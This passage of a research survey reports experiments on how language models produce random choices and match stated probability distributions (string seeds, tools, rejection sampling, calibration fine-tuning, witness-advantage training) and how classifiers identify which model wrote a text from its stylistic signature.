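The wording of the task mattered too. Of eight descriptions of a random 50/50 process, assigning patients to treatment or control groups consistently produced the most alternation, reaching 80% for Llama 3.1. In a real trial, a doctor who noticed that pattern could correctly guess the next patient's group four times out of five, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

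## Computing a random choice by reasoning or with tools

The remaining way for a model to match a target distribution is to compute each answer from a random seed. Models are much better at the arithmetic than at producing the seed.

### Converting a supplied number

To test the arithmetic alone, Gu and colleagues put a fresh random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt. When the options were equally likely, the models divided that interval into equal parts, as in the earlier colour example. For a bell curve, the models used the number as the share of the curve that should lie below their answer. In one prompt, the number was about 0.0250, and the curve had a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.5% of any bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below its mean, so Qwen3-32B subtracted 1.96 from −23 and answered −24.96.

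The table gives p-values for six sizes of Qwen3. As before, a value above 0.05 is a pass.

| Parameters | Digits 0 to 9 | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Without a seed, the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models had failed both tests. The four identical values for digits probably mean that those models converted the same seeds without error. Larger models also handled harder targets, such as four directions with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Gu and colleagues warn that conversion may still fail as the calculation gets more complex.

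### Simulating or running a generator

A pseudo-random number generator is a program that applies a fixed arithmetic rule to a starting number, called a seed, to produce numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of such a program and a different seed for each call, but no way to run it. Qwen3-8B worked out the correct digit by reasoning in 97.5% of calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B in 21.3%. Models had trouble with a generator for the bell curve, which needs two random numbers per answer. By the second number, the program's internal value had grown so large that the models made multiplication errors.

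When the researchers asked the models to make up the seed as well, the answers became biased again, because the models chose some seeds more often than others. The generator can't remove this bias, because if a model only uses five seeds, the program can return at most five different results.

A model that runs code to make a random choice can still get non-random results if the random number generator is poorly seeded. The Gemini models wrote short Python programs that called the standard random number function, but the results were far from random, probably because the software running the code started every program from the same fixed seed. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Even with seeding from the time, calls made at almost the same moment could favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues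 suggest giving models a generator that keeps its state between calls, so that each call gets the next number in one long sequence.

Foster gave models a simpler tool that returned a new random number between 0 and 1, up to four times per decision. The models had to decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a letter. With the tool, they followed the stated percentages closely. Showing them their earlier choices instead didn't solve the problem.

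Some models also have trouble calling a tool correctly. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 two random number tools for open-ended requests, such as naming a horse. The model often used the wrong function name or inputs. On average, 5.7 of eight responses to the same request were meaningfully different with the tools, compared with 4.7 without them. Another method that used no tools averaged 6.2.

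### A random string as the seed

That method, also called String Seed of Thought, prompts the model to write a random string of characters and then compute its answer from the string. The model does both steps in one response, with no seed in the prompt.

In one of Misaki and Akiba's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to simulate a fair coin flip. It wrote a string of 32 letters, digits and symbols, and its rule was that an odd sum of the characters' standard numerical codes meant tails. It found that 13 of the codes were odd, which makes the sum odd, so the result was tails.

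For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the model used a more complex calculation. It went through the string one character at a time, multiplying a running total by 256, adding the character's code, and keeping only the last two digits. Totals below 30 counted as heads, because they make up 30 of the 100 possible totals. The final total was 29, so the model answered heads. A target of 1% would need only a different cut-off.

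DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up the codes when the options were equally likely and often switched to the running total when they were not. The prompt didn't specify either calculation.

### Why adding up characters reduces bias

Combining many biased choices can give a nearly fair one. Suppose a model simulating coin flips gives heads 85% of the time. It makes ten independent flips, then answers according to whether the number of heads is even or odd.

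After one flip, the probability of an even number of heads is 0.15, which is 0.35 away from fair. After two flips, it is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, which is 0.245 away. Each further flip multiplies the distance by 0.7, so after ten flips it is

½ × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.014.

The even answer therefore comes up about 51.4% of the time, although every single flip was badly biased.

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. A model adds up the codes of n characters, divides by the number of options M, and uses the remainder to pick an option. If M is a prime number and the characters are independent, the total variation (TV) distance between the outcome distribution and an even choice is at most

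½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ).

dᵢ is the TV distance from uniform of the remainder that character i would give by itself. For the coin, M is 2 and every d is 0.35, which gives the same 0.014. A second term, omitted here, accounts for sampling noise when a researcher estimates the distribution from a limited number of calls. For an uneven target distribution, the model can pick evenly from a larger range, such as 0 to 99, and assign each option its share of the range.

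The bound shrinks as the string gets longer, provided most of the d values are below ½. A single unbiased character makes the product zero, however biased the others are.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If all ten flips were copies of the first, the number of heads would be ten or zero, and the answer would always be "even". A model sees the characters it has already written, so its next character can depend on them. Misaki and Akiba prove a second bound that allows such dependence. This bound requires every character to have some minimum probability whatever came before it, and it requires a formula chosen at random from a suitable family instead of the simple sum.

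They also examined 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 45 characters. The parity of one character's code was almost unrelated to the parity of the next, with a total variation distance of 0.016 between the observed pairs and independent ones. The check only compared characters up to three places apart, so it could have missed longer patterns.

### How well the string method works

Misaki and Akiba compared the string method with a plain prompt that also asked the model to reason before answering. The table gives TV distances averaged over ten sets of 100 calls. In the nine-option target, one option has a probability of 36% and the others have 8% each.

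| Model | 30/70 coin, plain | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the random number generator, although sets of 100 calls are too small to detect slight biases. GPT-4o and o4-mini improved a lot but still missed the 30/70 target by more than noise would explain.

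In further tests with 2 to 64 options, DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the target with the string method than with any alternative. One alternative used 50 rewordings of the prompt and shuffled the options. It did well when the options were meant to be equally likely but worse when they weren't, because shuffling can cancel a preference for a position but can't produce a requested imbalance. Putting a fresh random string in each prompt also helped, but for uneven targets the model did better with strings it wrote itself, perhaps because those were easier to process.

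The method helped less with continuous quantities. When DeepSeek-R1 chose decimals between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its answers and the target fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. With 100 draws, a perfect sampler would have an average gap of about 0.09.

The string method can also fail when a model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the method than without it on a fair coin, so Misaki and Akiba looked at 1,000 of its responses. The model had started 947 of the strings with a 7. In 50 responses, it based its answer only on the first character, and 45 of those strings started with a 7. Those 50 answers were almost all tails, while the other 950 were split almost evenly.

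### String length, reasoning and model strength

A longer string provides more randomness but also gives the model more chances to make an arithmetic mistake. Misaki and Akiba tested this on the nine-option target by telling DeepSeek-R1 how long to make its string.

| Requested characters | TV distance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.26 |

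Eight characters gave almost no improvement over the plain prompt's error of 0.46. The error was lowest at 24 characters and rose at longer lengths, probably because the model made more mistakes.

Small models sometimes did worse with the method. Qwen3-1.7B got closer to a 30/70 coin, but its error on a fair coin, measured with a different distance metric, became about five times as large. Reasoning training seems to matter as well as size. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained for reasoning improved on all five targets, while the ordinary version of the same size got worse on the two targets with equal probabilities.

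More reasoning helped when the model used it to build and process a string. Misaki and Akiba asked an open model, s1.1-32B, for random numbers from 0 to 127. The numbers became more uniform as they increased its reasoning from 512 to 30,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped less without a string. *Flipping Against All Odds* asked models for up to 500 words of analysis before a coin flip. Llama 3.1 70B improved slightly, but two other models showed no consistent gain.

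Even long reasoning can't replace the decoder's randomness. At temperature 0, s1.1-32B wrote more complex strings when it reasoned for longer, but each prompt contained the model's previous strings, so no two prompts were the same. In independent calls with one fixed prompt, a model at temperature 0 would normally write the same string, and so give the same answer, every time.

### Why step-by-step instructions failed for GPT-4o

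Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to compute its choices, but this hardly helped. In one prompt, they asked the model to make up a number between 0 and 1 and then choose the option whose share of the interval contained that number. The average TV distance over their five targets was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a plain request. By contrast, the string method reduced the same model's error on a 30/70 coin from 0.30 to 0.11.

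For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o was supposed to calculate a number and answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. Over 200 responses, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. It applied the rule correctly each time, so it answered A in every response rather than about 70% of them.

The model also failed at the second step on two other targets. Its answer matched its own number in only 37.5% of responses for a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and in 20% for a non-uniform choice among five options.

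The two methods differ mainly in how much the answer depends on a single biased value. A made-up number that decides the answer alone passes on its full bias, but biases largely cancel when many characters contribute, as in the example of ten coin flips. DeepSeek-R1's results support this explanation, since strings of 24 characters helped and strings of eight barely did.

Having enough tokens to calculate may also matter. Jang and colleagues normally limited replies to 50 tokens, too few to write a string and add up its codes, while Baldelli and colleagues allowed 2,048 when they used the string method as a comparison for their own. In another of Jang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4o had to go through four steps silently and give only the result. Its average TV distance was 0.43, and it missed the 70/30 target by exactly as much as before. Neither study ran both methods under the same token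 limit, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from combining characters and how much from having enough tokens to do it.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

*Flipping Against All Odds* instead uses verbalized rejection sampling. An ordinary program proposes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model receives the proposal and the target distribution, then accepts or rejects the proposal. If the model rejects it, the program draws another, and the process repeats until the model accepts one.

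If the target is 70% ones, the model should accept every 1 and three sevenths of the zeros, or about 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it would then accept about 50 ones and 21 zeros, so about 70% of the accepted digits would be ones.

Accepting 43% of the zeros is itself a random choice that the model can get wrong, but an error here affects the final result less. If the model accepts 53% of the zeros instead, the share of ones falls only to about 65%, so an error of 10 percentage points becomes one of about 5. For a 50/50 target, the model should accept everything, so it doesn't need to make this random choice at all. The benefit shrinks as the target approaches 0% or 100%.

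The researchers tested 101 targets from 0% to 100%, with 100 samples for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average total variation distance fell from 0.20 with direct requests to 0.06. A perfect sampler would score about 0.03. Three other models also improved, and in most comparisons the error fell by more than half.

Part of the gain came from the wording of the prompt. When the program always proposed a 1, which removed the outside randomness, Llama's error was still only 0.12, even though the model often got the acceptance probability wrong. When the researchers told it how to calculate that probability correctly, the error rose to 0.18. With random proposals, the correct calculation raised the error only slightly, from 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from the procedure itself.

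### Mixed strategies in games

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that chooses moves at random with set probabilities, such as the best plan for guarding the four servers. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe mixed strategy is to play each move with probability one third. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player who does this has an expected score of zero against any opponent.

Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100-game matches against ten programs designed to find patterns. The programs had access to every earlier move, while the model had access to none. With the string method, the model's average score was close to zero. It scored lower when prompted to use equilibrium play without a string, and it consistently lost when prompted only to play well and vary its moves. The string method protected the model from consistent losses, but random play can't average above zero, even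 against a weak opponent.

These opponents had to learn the model's habits during the match. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) used a tougher opponent, which could query the model and choose its move based on the results. If a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, such an opponent can always play paper, winning 50% of games and losing 20%.

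Most players know the right mix for rock-paper-scissors. Foster's game is harder because the player has to work out the mix. In one version, the prizes are as follows, with Row's prize first in each pair.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 80q + 10(1 − q) dollars from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q is 1/8, so in equilibrium Column plays Left one time in eight. The same calculation with Column's prizes shows that Row should play Top half the time. Because Row's mix depends on Column's prizes, Row's $80 prize changes only Column's mix.

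The models did not follow this logic. When Row's top prize was eight times the base prize, all six models, after reasoning, played Top in at least 95% of games. Human participants in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt played Top 96% of the time. In the version shown, an opponent who knew of this tendency could always play Right. A model that plays Top 97% of the time would then earn about $10.30 per game, compared with $18.75 in equilibrium.

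Choosing Top can be reasonable in a single game against a stranger, since it has the higher expected payoff whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. A habit of choosing Top becomes a disadvantage when opponents can learn it. As Foster notes, many users may rely on the same model, so an opponent could learn its habits by playing against one user and exploit them against another.

Playing as Column, the models responded in the right direction but mostly by the wrong amount. When Row's top prize rose from four to eight times the base prize, the equilibrium share of Left fell from 25% to 12.5%. GPT-6 Luna's share fell from 33.6% to 23.1%, and the shares of four of the other models changed by less than 3 percentage points.

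When Row's top prize was only twice the base prize, Row's overall share of Top was close to the correct 50%, but only because Foster reversed the order of the actions in half the prompts. Instead of randomizing, the three commercial models each chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 348 of their 360 games as Row.

The random number tool helped models carry out a mix that the prompt specified, but most models remained exploitable when they had to choose the mix themselves.

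### Does a computed choice count as control?

The string method came close to control, as defined earlier, across targets with two to 64 options, at least for the strongest models. The model only does arithmetic on randomness supplied by the decoder, but this doesn't rule out control, because a direct answer also gets its randomness from the decoder. The string method spreads that randomness over many tokens, so no single token needs an exact probability.

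Results that depend on outside help are weaker evidence that a model can control its own output statistics than results from the string method. When a prompt or tool supplies the random number, the model contributes only the rule that turns it into an answer. Verbalized rejection sampling also needs a program to make the proposals and repeat the calls. As with verbalized sampling, this help doesn't matter to a user who only wants the right percentages.

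Even the string method depends on the user to suggest it. The models Foster tested had room to reason and were told to think step by step, but without a tool they almost never chose the less likely letter. The models Misaki and Akiba tested did much better when the prompt told them to write a string and use it, and a version of that prompt only a few lines long worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1. A test with a plain prompt can therefore underestimate how well a model could control its answers if it used a procedure like this.

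The calculation also needs to appear in the text. Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may otherwise invent a derivation without using the string. Writing out the calculation also lets anyone who can see the string check the answer by repeating the arithmetic.

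## Training models to sample from a stated distribution

The string method needs a special prompt and a written calculation for every answer. Training could instead correct the model's probabilities, so that a plain request for one answer is enough. In 2026, two research groups trained small and mid-sized open models to match stated distributions much more closely, though this sometimes weakened other abilities.

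### Why a reward for one answer is not enough

Baldelli and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to teach a model to get these probabilities right. A base model learns to predict human-written text, which rarely contains many fair draws for the same request. Post-training then favours answers that complete a task or that people prefer.

Fixed rewards for single answers favour collapse, even if the rewards match the target distribution. With a reward of 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails, a model that follows a 70/30 instruction exactly receives 0.58 on average, while one that always answers heads receives 0.70. If both answers receive the same reward because both are valid, every split averages the same reward, so the reward does not push the model towards 70/30.

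Rewarding variety can make a model worse at matching a stated distribution. Arabi and colleagues trained a model with a reward for valid answers and a bonus for spreading its probability more widely. Its median excess TV on most of the training targets was 0.66, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. The bonus doesn't depend on the target, and some targets need less randomness than the model already has, such as a coin that should land on heads only 0.5% of the time.

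Supervised training can express the target because it penalises answers differently. It draws an answer from the target distribution, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. For the 70/30 coin, if the model answers heads with probability p, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p is 0.7. A model that almost always answers heads gets a huge penalty whenever the draw is tails.

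In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues used this kind of training to make models spread their answers over many valid options (*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*). According to Arabi and colleagues, Zhang's team trained for at most 50 steps and reported little change on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability.

### Calibration fine-tuning

In May 2026, Baldelli and colleagues extended supervised training to a much wider range of distributions, using a method they call calibration fine-tuning. They wrote 1,988 training prompts, each a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. The prompts cover 24 families of distributions, including bell curves and binomial distributions. They compared two kinds of training target.

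With soft targets, the model learns from the correct probability of every possible next token, calculated as in the earlier example of writing a number from 1 to 100 digit by digit. The penalty at each step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ q(v) ln(q(v) / π(v)),

where q(v) is the target probability of token v and π(v) is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the target is 70/30 and the model gives the likelier answer a probability of 99.9%, the divergence is about 1.46, mainly because the other answer is 300 times too rare.

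With hard targets, the researchers drew one number from the distribution and trained the model to write it. A single draw contains little information about the distribution, so they used 32 draws per prompt over the course of training. This took 1,988 updates, compared with 189 for soft targets.

They applied both methods to 12 instruction-following models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. On four GPUs, the median run took less than two minutes with soft targets and about 18 minutes with hard targets.

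The table shows the error for four of the models on 12 families absent from training, and on new parameter settings for the 24 training families. The error is the Wasserstein-1 distance divided by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler of a bell curve would have an error of about 0.01.

| Model | New families, before | Soft | Hard | New parameters, before | Soft | Hard |
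|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Across all 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The improvement for GPT-OSS-20B is overstated because a few extremely large numbers roughly doubled its original error. Even the best trained models still have much higher error than a perfect sampler would.

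Some of the new families, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends, closely resemble the training families. Others are quite different. One has four peaks, while no training family has more than one inside its range. The new families also include a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities, similar to the requests in earlier sections.

The models learned more than the wording of the training prompt. Baldelli and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, including one that put the parameters in a computer-readable format. For every model, next-token probabilities were closer to the target with the worst version after training than with the best version before training. Soft-target training also beat the string method on every model, though many of the models often failed to produce a valid number with the string method.

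The gap between soft and hard targets seems to depend mostly on the amount of training. When the researchers gave four models about as many soft-target updates as hard-target ones, the models sampled about equally well with either method. On its own benchmark, calibration fine-tuning did better than the method of Zhang and colleagues. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, each method did better on two of four models when neither had trained on the task being tested.

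### Effects on other tasks

An ordinary random number generator samples from a written-down distribution more exactly and with less compute. Baldelli and colleagues argue that training is more useful when nobody can list the options in advance, as in a request for a random city. They tested 102 such requests, with 100 independent calls each.

When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" in 80% of calls before training and about 40% afterwards, which is still far above an even share. The four cities that Gemma 3 27B named most often made up 74% of its answers before training, 15% after training with soft targets, and 24% after training with hard targets.

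The next table shows the average share of distinct answers among the 100 calls and the accuracy on 100 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Distinct answers, before | Soft | Hard | Arithmetic, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 39% | 30% | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 49% | 36% | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 32% | 21% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
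| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 73% | 77% | 62% | 2% | 3% |

Eight of the 12 models gave clearly more varied answers after either kind of training. The two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model gave less varied answers. Since these requests have no stated target, more variety doesn't necessarily mean better control.

The medical multiple-choice task from an earlier section does have a target, because the prompt asks for correct answers spread evenly over A to D. Soft-target training reduced Qwen3-14B's total variation (TV) distance from an even spread from 0.28 to 0.18. GPT-OSS-20B seemed to improve more, from 0.17 to 0.06, but the share of its responses that were usable questions fell from 100% to 21%. If unusable responses count as a fifth outcome with a target probability of zero, its TV distance rose to 0.79.

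Arithmetic accuracy fell most on average, but the drops varied widely. GPT-OSS-20B lost almost all its ability to solve the word problems, while the changes for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B were small enough to be noise. Qwen3-1.7B lost 21 percentage points after the short soft-target run but none after the run about ten times longer, so the loss doesn't simply grow with the amount of training.

Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may make models write less when a problem needs several steps. A general flattening of the models' probabilities is a less likely explanation, because 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text at least as well after soft-target training as before.

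### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues returned to reinforcement learning in September 2026, but made the reward for each answer depend on how often the model gives it. They started from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one a reward. Subtracting the group's average reward from a response's own reward gives its advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

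The new reward, which they call the witness advantage, is

2 × (q(x) − f(x)),

where q(x) is the target probability of the response's answer x, and f(x) is the share of the other responses in the group that give the same answer.

Suppose the target is 70% heads, and a group of ten responses contains nine heads and one tails. For each heads response, eight of the other nine are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 8/9), or about −0.38. For the tails response, none of the other nine is tails, so the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. The average reward is −0.28.

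| | Each heads response | The tails response |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share of the other nine responses | 0.89 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Advantage after subtracting the average | −0.10 | 0.88 |

Training on this group makes tails more likely and heads less likely. As tails becomes more common, its reward shrinks. At exactly 70% heads, both answers have an expected reward of zero, so training has a balance point at the target, which a fixed reward for each answer can't provide.

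Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average reward, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the outcome distribution and the target as steeply as possible. Subtracting the average shifts the equilibrium slightly towards fewer answers. If the model can set every probability freely, this shift is at most 1/(G − 2) in TV distance for a group of G responses, which is about 0.016 for the groups of 64 they used.

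The formula leaves out the response being scored because counting it would make rare answers look more common than they are. In the example, the single tails response would count as 10% of the group even if the model's true rate were 1%. The reward for rare answers would then be too small, which would again push the model towards fewer distinct answers.

### One score for the whole group

Giving every response in a group the same score provides no training signal, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Suppose the shared score is based on the group's TV distance from the target. The group of nine heads and one tails has a TV distance of 0.2, so every response would get a reward of −0.2. The average would also be −0.2, and subtracting it would leave every response with an advantage of zero.

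To get some training signal, Arabi and colleagues split 256 responses into four groups of 64 and compared the groups' scores. Heads and tails in the same group still got the same advantage, even when only one of them was too common. On most of the training targets, the median TV distance started and ended at 0.55. This method came closer to the witness advantage on new families of distributions. With groups of 64, it removed about 30% of the excess TV and the witness advantage removed about 34%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

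The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. The researchers tested a simpler reward that showed only whether an answer was too common or too rare. It worked about as well as the full reward on most distributions but failed on Zipf distributions, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare. If an outcome should appear once in 1,000 draws, then among 63 other responses it is either absent and counted as too rare, or makes up at least 1.6% and is counted as too common. The simpler reward therefore tends to push the outcome's probability up to about 1.1%, whatever the target. After training on Zipf distributions, the median TV distance was 0.60 with the simpler reward and 0.10 with the full reward.

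### Gains compared with supervised training

In the main experiment, which took about one GPU-hour, Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families. They also gave the same model supervised training on those targets. The table gives the median excess TV and scores on two general tests. The medians in the first two rows exclude Zipf distributions. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

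| | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New parameters | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| New families | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| MMLU score | 58% | 48% | 58% |
| IFEval score | 51% | 28% | 53% |

Supervised training was more accurate on familiar families, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison exaggerates this disadvantage because Arabi and colleagues didn't tune the supervised method to preserve those abilities. They gave it a learning rate five times as high and no penalty for moving away from the original model. In the previous experiment, supervised training had only mild effects on Qwen3-14B, which also shows that it doesn't have to do this much damage.

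Success on new families varied widely. The median excess TV fell from 0.61 to 0.14 on one family but stayed at about 0.62 on another, in which the model has to sample a number of empty boxes. Some errors also remained on familiar distributions. For the coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target.

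The method also worked on tasks closer to simulated surveys. In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model to draw coloured balls from an urn and to answer opinion questions according to stated percentages. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on a task about book preferences that the model had not trained on. When they left the percentages out and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56% to 69%. This run lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

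### Larger models and longer answers

Both methods changed only a model's weights, so the failures in earlier sections don't reflect a fixed limit of the architecture. The trained models come much closer to control as defined earlier, since their answers follow new distribution parameters and, less reliably, new families of distributions. Size alone didn't produce this ability. Without this training, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did slightly worse on Arabi and colleagues' new families than the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

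Neither set of results comes from a leading commercial model. Severe collapse could be a particular problem for the witness advantage, because if all the responses in a group are heads, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the average again leaves no signal. GPT-4o's logits for a 70/30 choice make the less likely answer almost impossible, so only about one in 40,000 groups of 64 responses would contain both answers. Supervised training avoids this problem because the training data include the missing answer.

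The trained answers were also mostly a single number or word. The witness advantage counts exact matches, so it would be of little use for essays, which are almost never identical. Arabi and colleagues propose measuring similarity between responses instead, but leave this for future work.

The gains may also not carry over to models that settle on an answer while reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off when they trained and tested sampling, and Arabi and colleagues limited training responses to 24 tokens.

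## Hiding or changing a stylistic signature

In the tasks described so far, models mostly chose among listed options. Writing style also consists of output statistics, but these are spread across a whole text and usually aren't listed. A stylistic signature is a set of small habits that make a writer or model recognisable, such as how often it uses long words or dashes. Even people's attempts at random digits contain patterns that help to identify them. To hide its signature, a model would have to change the rates of many habits at once, and to imitate someone else, it would have to match each of their rates.

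### How weak clues add up

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several possible sources. A simple one compares how likely each feature of the text is under each source. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those likelihoods is the feature's evidence, measured in nats. If the features are independent, the classifier can add up their evidence.

Suppose a text is equally likely to come from model A or model B, and 200 features each favour A by 0.05 nats. Each feature is about 5% more likely under A, so it is weak evidence by itself. Together they provide 10 nats, or odds of e¹⁰ (about 22,000 to 1) in favour of A. Removing one feature leaves 9.95 nats, or odds of about 21,000 to 1. Removing half the features still leaves odds of about 150 to 1.

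Real features don't all favor the same model. Suppose instead that each feature follows a bell curve whose averages for A and B differ by about a third of a standard deviation. Each feature then provides 0.05 nats of evidence on average, but it often favors the wrong model.

| Independent features | Texts assigned to the right model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 199 | 98.7% |
| 200 | 98.7% |

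Real features also overlap. A model that turns many verbs into nouns will tend to use longer words too, so 200 measured features provide less evidence than 200 independent ones.

### How recognisable models are

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a given response. After training on 10,000 responses from each model, the classifier was right for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers then removed or changed parts of the text and trained a new classifier each time.

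| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95% |
| The same words in random order | 89% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced | 73% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91% |
| Chinese translation by another model | 92% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58% |
| Letters in random order | 39% |

Classifiers can identify the source model of most responses from word choice alone. They can also recognise paraphrases and translations, so some of the signature lies in the content a model includes. But each classifier was trained on text altered in the same way as its test text, so these results don't show whether one trained only on original responses would recognise the altered versions.

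Temperature has little effect on the signature. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures had produced a response from Llama 3.1 8B. It was right only 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

More recent models are recognisable too. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Their classifier identified the model behind 81% of the original responses, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy fell to 72% after a full paraphrase, and to 56% when they also removed the paraphrase's opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. These figures are lower than Sun and colleagues', but this study compared more models, with far fewer training examples and a simpler classifier, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are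 harder to tell apart.

How easily a model can be identified depends heavily on the task. On one set of prompts, Modarres and colleagues could identify the model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but for only 36% of responses that rewrote a supplied text. Rewriting leaves a model fewer choices in which its habits can appear.

Current frontier models can recognise other models' writing without any training examples. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked Claude Fable 5.2 which model wrote each text, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those by models from eight other developers.

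Despite that first figure, a text that Fable attributes to Anthropic may have come from another company, because Fable and two other strong models also attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable rarely named the exact version, and it did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, so it may have missed the new versions because it knew little about them, even if their styles differ.

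### Grammar and storytelling

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could pick up a style from an example. They gave models roughly the first 500 words of human-written texts from six categories, including fiction, news and academic writing, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the human author's next 500 words on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

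GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as the human authors, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives) 2.1 times as often. It used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often as they did, and used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. Base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned versions did, so post-training seems to strengthen stylistic habits as well as preferences for certain numbers.

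The results also support the idea that a stylistic signature consists of many small clues. A classifier that only added up weighted features distinguished the instruction-tuned models from people about as well as a more complex classifier, which was typically 93% to 98% accurate. For the Llama base models, the additive classifier was only about 75% accurate.

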